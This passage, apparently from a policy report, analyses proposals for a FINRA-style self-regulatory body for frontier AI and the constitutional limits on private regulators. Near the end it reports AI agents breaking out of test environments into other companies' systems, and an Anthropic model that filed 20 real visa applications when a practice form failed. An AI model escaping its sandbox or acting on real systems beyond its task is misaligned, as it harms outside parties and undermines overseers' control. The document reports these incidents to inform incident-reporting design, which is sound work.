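AI developers have already experienced this kind of control. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department imposed export controls when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. A president who can dismiss the supervisor's leaders could use an SRO in the same way, for example to delay a model from a company that had criticised the administration.

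Secrecy would add to the danger. Tests of a frontier model might reveal abilities with military uses, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that careless handling of such findings could turn the body into a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies that lacks their legal safeguards. They suggest that a small group with security clearances pass on information about threats, so that the body can use government knowledge to improve its tests without letting officials write them. They would also decide from the start which results are public, which go only to the developer, and which are classified, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

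The long terms and protection from dismissal that Thomas proposes for board members are also meant to keep the board independent of the government. He would let the supervisor change rules only on subjects the law assigns to the SRO, and would require it to give reasons that a court could review. The supervisor's veto over board members is a weaker point in his design, because it could reject candidates until the board proposed an ally. The law could limit the supervisor to one or two vetoes per seat and require it to publish its reasons.

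Companies often describe ordinary supervision as a takeover, as parts of the electricity industry did in 2010. Carpenter and Moss's conditions can help distinguish the two if they are applied to officials instead of the industry. FERC's orders that year were based on a reliability problem that it explained publicly, and NERC could ask for a rehearing and then go to court. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI ended in private bargaining, which makes it much harder to judge whether officials were protecting the public or themselves.

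Industry capture and government control can also occur together. An administration determined to win a race with China might want fast releases as much as the developers do, and would have little reason to overrule a weak standard or a late warning. Independent governors would be the main check on both, but the industry and the supervisor could each veto their appointment. One inexpensive protection would be to require the body to log every contact from a company or an official about an open incident and publish the log after a fixed delay.

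## The constitutional limits on private regulators

An AI developer fined by a private regulator could challenge in court the regulator's right to impose the fine. Private organizations have regulated utilities and broker-dealers for decades, but federal judges have been more sceptical of private regulators since 2022. They now disagree about how much a private body may do before a government agency intervenes.

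### Two coal cases

The private nondelegation doctrine bars the federal government from giving its power to a private body without keeping control over how that body uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine's basic outline to two Supreme Court cases about coal.

The law in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) required smaller coal producers to follow the wages and hours that the largest producers had negotiated with their workers. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the large producers had business interests opposed to those of the smaller competitors bound by their terms.

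Congress then changed the law to let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, disapprove or modify. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld this system because the boards functioned "subordinately" to the commission. The producers still had a stake in the prices, but a public body now made the final decision.

Courts still ask whether the private body is subordinate to an agency. The Supreme Court most recently addressed this question in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund for telephone and internet service. The company estimates the fund's costs and the carriers' revenues, and the FCC uses these figures to set what each carrier must pay. Critics said the FCC merely rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court replied that the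 estimates could not take effect without the FCC's approval, and that it did not matter how freely the FCC gave it.

That helps a private regulator with a busy supervisor, but the case was easy because the FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget, and the company makes no policy. An AI body that decided which tests a model must pass would be much closer to the coal boards.

### Expulsion before review

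FINRA sanctioned the broker-dealer Alpine Securities in 2022 and later tried to expel it through an expedited procedure. According to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, Alpine argued that FINRA was either a private body with too much government power or a government body whose officers lacked a proper appointment.

The trial court refused to halt the case. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities*, the court held that FINRA was private, so the rules on appointing federal officers did not apply, and that the SEC's power to review every FINRA decision satisfied the nondelegation doctrine.

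On November 22, 2024, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, partly reversed that decision by two votes to one. It found that Alpine would probably win on one point, because expulsion would shut the firm out of the securities industry before the SEC had considered the merits. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) notes that the court considered this harm irreparable. Its narrow injunction let FINRA continue the hearing but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had completed its review or the time to request one had run out, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024) describes.

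The court did not resolve the broader questions about FINRA, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's wider challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning depends on how hard a sanction is to undo. A court can order a regulator to repay a fine, but it cannot easily revive a brokerage that has lost its customers. An order blocking a new AI model would fall between the two. The developer would survive, but if competitors were close behind, winning an appeal two months later would not restore its lead.

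### The horseracing cases

In 2020 Congress modeled the regulation of thoroughbred racing on the securities system. A private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, writes and enforces rules on doping and track safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The 2020 law did not give the FTC the power that the SEC has to rewrite the private body's rules.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the rule-writing system in November 2022 because of that omission. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. When members of the public objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view. The court therefore held that the Authority was not subordinate to the FTC. About six weeks later, Congress gave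 the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, in nearly the same words as the SEC's power. Three appeals courts have since accepted the system.

They have not agreed about enforcement.

| Date | Decision on enforcement |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Sixth Circuit, which includes Kentucky, upholds it |
| July 2024 | The Fifth Circuit strikes it down |
| September 2024 | The Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, upholds it |
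| October 2024 | The Supreme Court suspends the Fifth Circuit's ruling for the time being |
| June 2025 | The Supreme Court cancels all three judgments and orders the courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research* |
| December 2025 | The Sixth Circuit upholds it again |
| June 2026 | The Fifth Circuit strikes it down again |

The Supreme Court's June 2025 order did not decide any of the horseracing issues. Two of the three courts then reached the same conclusions as before, and the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by June 2026.

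Judge Duncan's 2026 opinion for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* treats investigating, searching, fining and suing as executive powers that a private body may use only under an agency's control. The Authority could do all of these without asking the FTC. The FTC could review a fine only after the Authority had searched the property, charged the owner and decided the case. The fine took effect immediately unless the FTC or one of its judges suspended it. If an owner settled, the case might never reach the FTC. The Authority could also sue for an injunction, a court order to stop a violation, with no FTC involvement before or after.

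Duncan compares this to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later. He also cites the case of a veterinarian who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An FTC judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to hear a further appeal.

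The Sixth Circuit gave more weight to what the FTC could do. The FTC could write rules that limited searches, gave suspects more rights or required FTC permission for each case, and it could reconsider every sanction from the beginning. Duncan answers that Congress assigned enforcement to the Authority, so the FTC cannot take it back by writing a rule.

The challengers attacked the whole statute instead of a particular penalty, so both courts required them to show that it could never operate lawfully. The Fifth Circuit thought they had shown this about enforcement, and the Sixth Circuit thought they had not. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) offers a counterexample. If the Authority watches a video of a race and finds that a jockey used his riding crop too often, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the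 Authority's finding is in effect a recommendation.

The jockey example is convincing for a short, public event that a second reviewer can easily check. It is much less convincing for a long investigation, where the searches and legal costs are a burden whatever the FTC later decides. AI cases would more often involve long investigations, and a developer that had handed over its internal records to investigators could not take the information back by winning an appeal.

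Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to settle the dispute. The Justice Department wants the Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case and hold the Sixth Circuit case in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service reported on September 8, 2026 that the petitions were still pending.

Until the Supreme Court rules, a cautious Congress would design an AI body to survive a challenge in the Fifth Circuit. A developer in Texas could sue there before the body had dealt with its first incident, because Judge Duncan allowed the horse owners to challenge the statute without waiting for a penalty.

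### Which template is safer to copy

The table compares the supervisors' powers. The last column follows the Fifth Circuit's reading, which the Justice Department disputes in part.

| Power | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC | FTC over the Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a rule before it takes effect | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite a rule | Yes | No, but it can order NERC to submit a new one | Yes, since December 2022 |
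| Review a penalty before it takes effect | Yes, for expulsions | Yes | Only if it suspends the penalty |
| Enforce the rules itself | Yes | Yes | No |
| Withdraw the body's recognition | Yes | Yes | No |

The SEC's relationship with FINRA is the safer model for rule-writing because the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit called that power the "key distinction" between FINRA and the horseracing authority, and Congress repaired the horseracing law by giving the FTC the same power. None of the recent cases concerned NERC, but a challenger could point out that FERC can only approve a standard or send it back, while the coal commission could also modify prices.

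NERC would have a good defense against a constitutional challenge. FERC judges whether a standard serves the public interest, so it can reject a policy it dislikes, a power the FTC lacked in 2022. Under *Consumers' Research*, an agency's power to refuse may be enough. If NERC kept sending FERC weak drafts, the public might go without a needed rule, but no private rule would bind anyone against FERC's wishes. A standard that FERC approved years ago and now opposes is a harder case. FERC can order NERC to change it but cannot write the replacement, so the old standard could keep binding companies while NERC worked on a new one.

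Some FINRA rules take effect on filing, or by default when the SEC misses its deadline. Copying this procedure for AI would be risky because a private rule can then bind companies without an agency having approved it. A law for AI could keep the deadline but treat a missed deadline as a rejection, or let the self-regulatory body ask a court to order the agency to decide.

FERC's system is safer for penalties because NERC must file each formal penalty with FERC and wait 30 days, while many of FINRA's decisions reach the SEC only if someone appeals. The safest design would combine the SEC's power to rewrite rules with the advance notice of penalties that FERC receives.

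Even that would leave some doubt about investigations, because FINRA and NERC can both open them without permission. Duncan distinguishes FINRA because the SEC can investigate and sue on its own, remove FINRA's board members for cause and end FINRA's role as a regulator. But he expressly leaves open whether FINRA is constitutional, and he notes that the older decisions upholding it did not address a nondelegation challenge to its executive power.

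In a small industry, challengers could also repeat the original complaint in *Carter Coal*, that companies were regulating their competitors. The horse owners lost this argument partly because the statute bars people with a financial interest in the horses from the Authority's board. An AI board with governors from the developers could not use the same defence. It would have to rely on its independent majority and the supervisor's control, which is another reason to keep industry governors out of individual cases.

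### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

For 90 years, Congress could protect the heads of certain agencies from dismissal for political reasons. President Trump tested this in 2025 by dismissing Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with him and overruled the precedent that had allowed the protection. The law firm MoloLamken notes that the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve.

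The SEC and FERC are the same general type of commission as the FTC. A president who dislikes a decision about a private regulator's rules can now threaten the commissioners' jobs, so making an AI supervisor formally independent would achieve little. Thomas concludes that Congress should choose the supervisor for its expertise, and that independence should come from the SRO's board, whose members the president cannot dismiss.

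The nondelegation doctrine limits how independent a private regulator can be. A private board is lawful only if it is subordinate to an agency, and the president now controls the agency. If the agency can rewrite the board's rules, overturn its decisions and reject its budget, a determined president can get the results he wants without dismissing any board member.

Thomas would also let only the board remove its members. The Horseracing Authority has the same arrangement, and Duncan counted it against the Authority. By contrast, he treated the SEC's power to remove FINRA's board members for cause as a sign of real control. Thomas's proposal would make the board more independent but weaken its legal position. A reasonable compromise would let the supervisor remove a member for serious misconduct, giving reasons that a court could review.

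Greater government control creates a different legal problem because it can make an organization subject to the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The clause requires the president to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint junior ones. Calling an organization private does not exempt it. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railway, the Supreme Court held that a corporation is part of the government if Congress creates it by special law for public purposes and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

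Under that test, the Fifth Circuit found the Horseracing Authority private because its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before the law passed and the government has no role in choosing its board. If Congress created an AI body itself and let the supervisor appoint most of its governors, the body would probably count as part of the government. The president might then be able to dismiss the governors, which would end the independence that Thomas wants. Thomas's suggestion that the law might name the first independent governors is therefore risky, though less so if the supervisor has no lasting power to appoint their successors.

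An SRO board could still provide some independence. It could publish its findings before the supervisor intervened, and the law could require the supervisor to explain publicly why it overruled them. A president could still impose a decision, but would find it harder to do so through private negotiations.

### The dispute over an AI body

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for limited government and free enterprise, thinks no such design can work. Morgan (2026), one of its lawyers, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA is unconstitutional because its staff examine firms, enforce federal law and write regulations, but none of them was appointed under the Appointments Clause. The Foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, and Morgan says an AI version would have the same defect.

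The argument has some official support. In a 2007 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel said that anyone with significant and continuing federal authority may be an officer, even if a private employer pays them. The Fifth Circuit considered that opinion and declined to follow it, because the Supreme Court has used the Amtrak test for three decades. Only the Supreme Court could replace that test. Morgan's objection is therefore weak under current law, but the Court has just overturned a precedent of similar importance and might be willing to reconsider this one.

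The Cato Institute objects on more practical grounds. It expects courts to demand close supervision of any body that can keep a model off the market, which would add to the delays it already fears. Cato would therefore leave research, testing and auditing to several specialised private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field. An agency would issue any penalties, suspensions and orders to disclose information, or would review them promptly and independently before they took effect.

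Joseph Hoefer, who works for a public affairs firm, gives the most direct reply in the Washington Examiner. He proposes to "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". A single private body could test models, investigate failures and recommend action, while a federal supervisor would approve binding rules and review serious sanctions before they took effect. He also wants membership to be voluntary at first, and any compulsory system to expire after five years unless Congress renews it.

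Cato and Hoefer would both leave the most coercive decisions to public bodies. They disagree mainly about whether one private body should do all the technical work. Dividing that work among several private bodies might make each one easier to defend in court, but any body that could issue orders would raise the same constitutional question.

Cato's warning about delay is only partly right. *Consumers' Research* requires an agency to have the final decision, but not to conduct a long review. A supervisor with its own experts on call might approve an uncontroversial order within an hour. Serious delays would come in disputed cases, where a company facing the loss of its main product has a strong claim to a careful hearing.

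### What is possible without a new law

AI developers could form a voluntary body now. If it only published tests and advice, the nondelegation doctrine would hardly apply, because the body would not be using government power, but antitrust law would be a bigger problem.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies face little risk under the Act when they share the technical signs of an attack. A joint promise to delay new models until they pass a test is riskier, because customers and smaller rivals could accuse the largest companies of agreeing to limit competition. Safety would be part of the companies' defence, but proving it might take years in court. A rule that every member must stop doing business with a developer that fails the test would be riskier still.

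Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 708 lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take under the agreement. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

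Under Thomas's plan, the new body would write testing guidelines and submit them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models. The government could then require compliance from companies that want federal contracts. That would give developers a strong reason to join, but membership would not be compulsory, because a company could refuse the contracts. The antitrust defence would not cover anything outside the agreement. Such an agreement would suit shared testing and incident drills better than punishment.

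### The powers a supervisor would need

Taken together, the cases suggest a minimum list of powers for the supervisor of a compulsory AI body.

- **Rules:** approve every binding rule before it takes effect, order a new rule by a fixed date, and rewrite or cancel any rule.
- **Investigations:** see every open case, stop or take over any of them, and approve compulsory demands for records or testimony.
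- **Penalties:** review a fine before the company has to pay it, and a suspension or exclusion before it takes effect.
- **Direct enforcement:** investigate and penalise a developer itself, and bring any lawsuit.
- **Control of the body:** approve its budget, decide which companies must join, remove governors for cause, and withdraw the body's recognition.

Advance approval of compulsory demands is the most burdensome item, and the Sixth Circuit would probably not require it. But an AI body might have only a dozen members and make only a few dozen such demands a year, so one official could handle them. Advance approval would be much harder for the Horseracing Authority, which had published more than 3,300 enforcement rulings by June 2026.

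### Emergency orders

An incident centre needs no special authority to warn the public or ask a company to switch something off, because the company can refuse. The legal difficulty begins when the centre issues an order, as it might if it found at 2 a.m. that a developer's model was breaking into hospital networks and the developer refused to suspend it.

The safest course is for the centre to send its evidence to an official at the supervising agency, who signs the order. The private body does the technical work and a public officer makes the decision, much as in *Sunshine Anthracite*. The law would have to give the agency this power and name a properly appointed official who can act at any hour.

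The developer might not be entitled to a hearing before its model is suspended. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city officials to seize spoiled poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. The same reasoning could support a short suspension of a dangerous model, with a hearing within days. But the officials in Chicago were public employees, so the case does not show that a private body could do the same.

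Congress might instead let the private body issue the order itself under a rule the supervisor had approved in advance. The rule could cover only attacks in progress, and an order could lapse after 24 hours unless the supervisor confirmed it. The Sixth Circuit would probably accept this. The D.C. Circuit might too, because a day's suspension does much less lasting damage than expulsion from an industry. The Fifth Circuit would be the least likely to accept it, since a private body would still have used coercive power before an agency had reviewed the case.

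During a voluntary phase, developers could agree by contract to obey such orders. This would avoid most of the constitutional problem, but a developer that broke its promise would face only a claim for breach of contract, which would not help the hospitals that night. Contracts would also offer less legal protection once membership became compulsory, because companies would no longer have freely agreed to the terms.

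Requiring an official's signature would add little delay if the agency had someone on duty who understood the evidence, but it would also let the administration veto the body's response to any emergency. If the official refused to sign for political reasons, the centre could still publish its warning, but it would have no legally safe way to make the developer act.

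## The proposals for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

Between April and July 2026, a law student, Google, the head of Google's AI laboratory and, according to press accounts, the Treasury Secretary each proposed a regulator for frontier AI modeled on FINRA. In the three published proposals, the industry would fund the regulator and the federal government would supervise it. The proposals differ on how the regulator could stop a release, but all three give far more space to testing new models than to handling incidents.

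### Thomas's two versions

In his April version, Thomas, the law student, proposed that Congress create a new supervising agency and require AI companies above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join an SRO. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing voluntary group, as that SRO. The SRO's rules would cover catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that act dangerously on their own. They could require a minimum testing period before release, or require developers to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety.

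By July, Thomas had changed his mind about which agency should be the supervisor. He now wanted to build the supervisor out of CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department. He wrote that the SEC has unmatched experience supervising SROs but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyber or biological attack. He also proposed that a company be required to join if it maintained a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models on the market exceed that threshold. The supervisor could change it, and could add a company that had clearly structured itself to avoid it.

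Every model would have to pass safety tests before use, including models used only by the developer's own staff. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. American cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model only after the SRO had certified it. The supervisor would keep a register of approved open-weight models, and any company that deployed one would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards.

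The main attraction is still that one set of rules would bind every developer. Thomas also sees a political bargain, because the industry wants a federal law that overrides state AI laws, safety advocates want binding rules, and neither side can get its wish alone. Under Thomas's proposal, the SRO would write most of the rules and carry out most of the examinations, though a supervisor could overrule it. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts only a much narrower role for SROs. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

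Thomas borrows one idea from NERC, its Reliability and Security Technical Committee. Each developer would appoint a safety officer, and the officers would form a committee that could warn the SRO's board directly about new risks. Officers who approved safety tests might also need a licence from the SRO, which would give them professional standing to protect if an employer pressed them to approve a bad result. The committee could pass warnings quickly among members who already knew one another, but they would be company employees with other jobs. Thomas does not propose an incident centre with its own analysts and a watch team.

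### Google's FARO

Google's June paper links to Thomas's April article and proposes the same basic form of organization. Its precedents include NERC, FINRA, the state bar associations and the American Medical Association. The American Medical Association is an odd choice, because state boards license doctors, who can practise without joining it.

A company that develops a frontier model would become a member of FARO. Google would start with the 10²⁶-operation threshold, although it considers operation counts a poor measure of risk. FARO or a federal standards institute would then replace the threshold with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Google names the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervisors. Thomas rejects Energy because it lacks a regulatory culture.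 However, the department has relevant experience with incidents because it helps run the electricity industry's CRISP sensors.

Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and tested the model appropriately. Auditors would check once a year whether it had kept to the framework. Google says FARO would verify safety practices before a launch, but does not explain what would happen if FARO disagreed with the developer. In the early years, a developer might therefore be able to release a model once it had filed the attestation, without waiting for FARO's approval.

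FARO could begin work before experts agree on which tests a safe model must pass, which may take years. But a developer with a vague framework could pass an audit more easily than one that made strict promises. Annual audits also look slow for this industry. David Robinson, who recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, said that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (2026).

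Google wants a single federal approach to incident reporting. Before a release, FARO would verify that the developer had a plan for responding to critical incidents. The paper does not specify who would receive incident reports, how soon they would be due, or who would warn other companies. Google presents NERC as a model but does not mention the E-ISAC.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes defining a frontier model by its scores on benchmarks that a new standards body would choose and regularly update. The rules could apply to any model above the thresholds, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help test for dangers to national security, but Hassabis does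 not name a supervisor for the standards body.

At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for review "up to 30 days before release". That wording makes 30 days the maximum, and a developer in a hurry might offer only a few. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would build up its own set of secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

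This gradual start would let the body discover bad tests before they kept a safe model off the market. But the voluntary phase would have no obvious end, because someone would have to declare the tests reliable enough to become compulsory, and developers would have reason to keep finding faults in them. Thomas reports that Hassabis wanted the body operating before the end of 2026.

Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. No single company can slow the others down, but an agreement to do so is the kind that draws the most scrutiny under antitrust law. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let developers coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that they could look like "moat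 digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

Hassabis cites only FINRA as a model. He discusses incidents in one sentence, proposing that developers work with the body on critical vulnerabilities after a release. Much of what went wrong in 2026 happened before release. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes AI agents that broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. A review in the last month before release would have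 come too late to prevent accidents like these, though a body that also supervised testing might have helped.

### The plan inside the administration

The administration's own plan is known mainly from press reports. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a July 20 reprint of a Bloomberg report, described an independent regulator that would vet models for safety with industry input. Thomas, citing Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, that the new body would report to the SEC, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it.

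The legal argument for choosing the SEC is good, because the agency already knows how to control a private regulator and courts are used to the arrangement. But as Thomas pointed out, SEC staff could not judge for themselves whether a model was dangerous. FINRA is the only precedent in these accounts, which leave open who would have to join, whether the body could block a release, and what it would do about incidents.

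The plan then appears to have stalled. Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, cites unnamed sources who said the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private AI regulator. The sources said progress stopped after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation, and that officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

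### A body without a supervisor

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details come from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or in early 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

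SAFA would support outside testing before release, certify auditors and set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents. Its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself or how to divide that work with CAISI. They did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to take part at first. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

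SAFA could start before Congress acts, and its reporting standards might later become the basis for a legal requirement, much as NERC's voluntary standards did. Until then, it would have no more power to make a reluctant member comply than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had, and unlike INPO, it would have no government regulator working alongside it.

| | Who must join | Main work | Power to block a release | Supervisor | Incidents |
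|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, July | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Rules, tests and examinations | Yes | An agency built from CAISI | Safety officers can warn the board |
| Google | The same at first, then a test of capabilities | Standards and audits | Unclear | Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Response plans, with reporting named briefly |
| Hassabis | Developers whose models pass set benchmarks, after a voluntary phase | Tests before release | Yes, after the voluntary phase | A federal agency, not named | Fixing vulnerabilities after release |
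| Administration plan, as reported | Unclear | Vetting models | Unclear | SEC | Unclear |
| SAFA, as reported | Nobody | Standards and certifying auditors | None announced | None | Standards for reporting |

### Designs that rely on a public agency

Amodei has proposed a federal agency modeled on aviation safety regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can ground the aircraft later. An AI agency with similar powers could block or suspend a model without raising the private nondelegation problem, because government officials would make the decision. But such an agency can still come to depend on the industry. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

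Amodei and the supporters of an SRO disagree less than it sounds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before the public could use them. They disagree about who should employ the examiners.

OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would build on CAISI by requiring developers to submit frontier models to it for evaluation before release. This would use an existing team and avoid a long argument over a new institution. However, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore have little effect unless CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every new model, which is doubtful at present. The agency has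 a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects Congress to ask whether changes in its leadership and staffing have weakened it.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let a regulator set binding standards that could become stricter but never looser. The government could also act against an imminent threat not foreseen in the standards, subject to prompt review by a judge. Most of the SRO proposals have no provision for such an emergency. The one-way rule is less attractive, because some early tests will probably measure the wrong thing, and companies could argue for years about whether replacing one counted as loosening the standard.

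Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, published a framework in October that covers incidents more fully than any of the SRO proposals. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), developers would have to report material incidents promptly, including loss of control over an AI agent, dangerous cyber capabilities, the failure of a critical safeguard, and unsafe attempts by AI systems to improve themselves. The list is useful because a failed safeguard may count even if nobody is harmed. But "material" and "promptly" would need definitions, and the electricity industry reported almost nothing for years under a definition that was too narrow.

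### Designs that rely on private verifiers

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Joining one would be voluntary, but members would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies could try different methods, but they might also compete for members by being lenient.

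Ball answers that the government could withdraw a body's licence after a serious lapse by one member, and all its members would lose their legal protection. Members would therefore want strict rules for one another. Thomas replies that this pressure weakens when a body has few members. His objection is strong here because the frontier industry might have only a dozen companies, split among all the bodies.

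California has adopted a related idea in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed by November. The law creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety. Thomas criticized an earlier version in April because developers could choose whether to take part and had no direct role in setting the standards, though someone worried about capture might see the second point as an advantage. On November 18 Newsom published recommendations that would go further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set minimum standards, require independent testing from training onwards, expand incident reporting, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations would need legislation.

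The law professor Stavros Gadinis favours an independent standards board, with auditors checking whether developers meet its standards. Company accounting works roughly this way. One private board writes the accounting standards, audit firms check companies' accounts against them, and another board inspects the audit firms. Separating these jobs makes it harder for a developer to influence all of them at once. But Congress created the board that inspects audit firms only in 2002, after Enron's auditor had approved misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company. Audits also examine past conduct, so neither the standards board nor the auditors would be much help during an attack.

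### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Under the accord, as described in National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, a developer should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and give an independent board committee responsibility for the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

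The document is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". No agency supervises it, no company pays a levy, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. None of the four layers requires a developer to tell the government or another developer about an incident. Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that the document was "no substitute for hard law".

In its favour, the Accord commits six rivals to outside audits, including Meta, which SAFA's founders did not expect to take part at first. It also acknowledges that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" later. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, notes this and warns that such a law would put newcomers at a disadvantage. The signatories already have safety teams and board committees, so they could easily comply, while smaller companies would have to build these from nothing. The worry is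 reasonable, but a law could avoid the problem by exempting companies below the frontier, as Hassabis proposes.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA as SEC chair in Trump's first term. Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, help him lead it. The announcement, printed in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), mentions neither incident reporting nor self-regulation.

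Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force has 120 days under its charter to deliver a report on AI's risks and on standards for advanced models, and will consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and hacks. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

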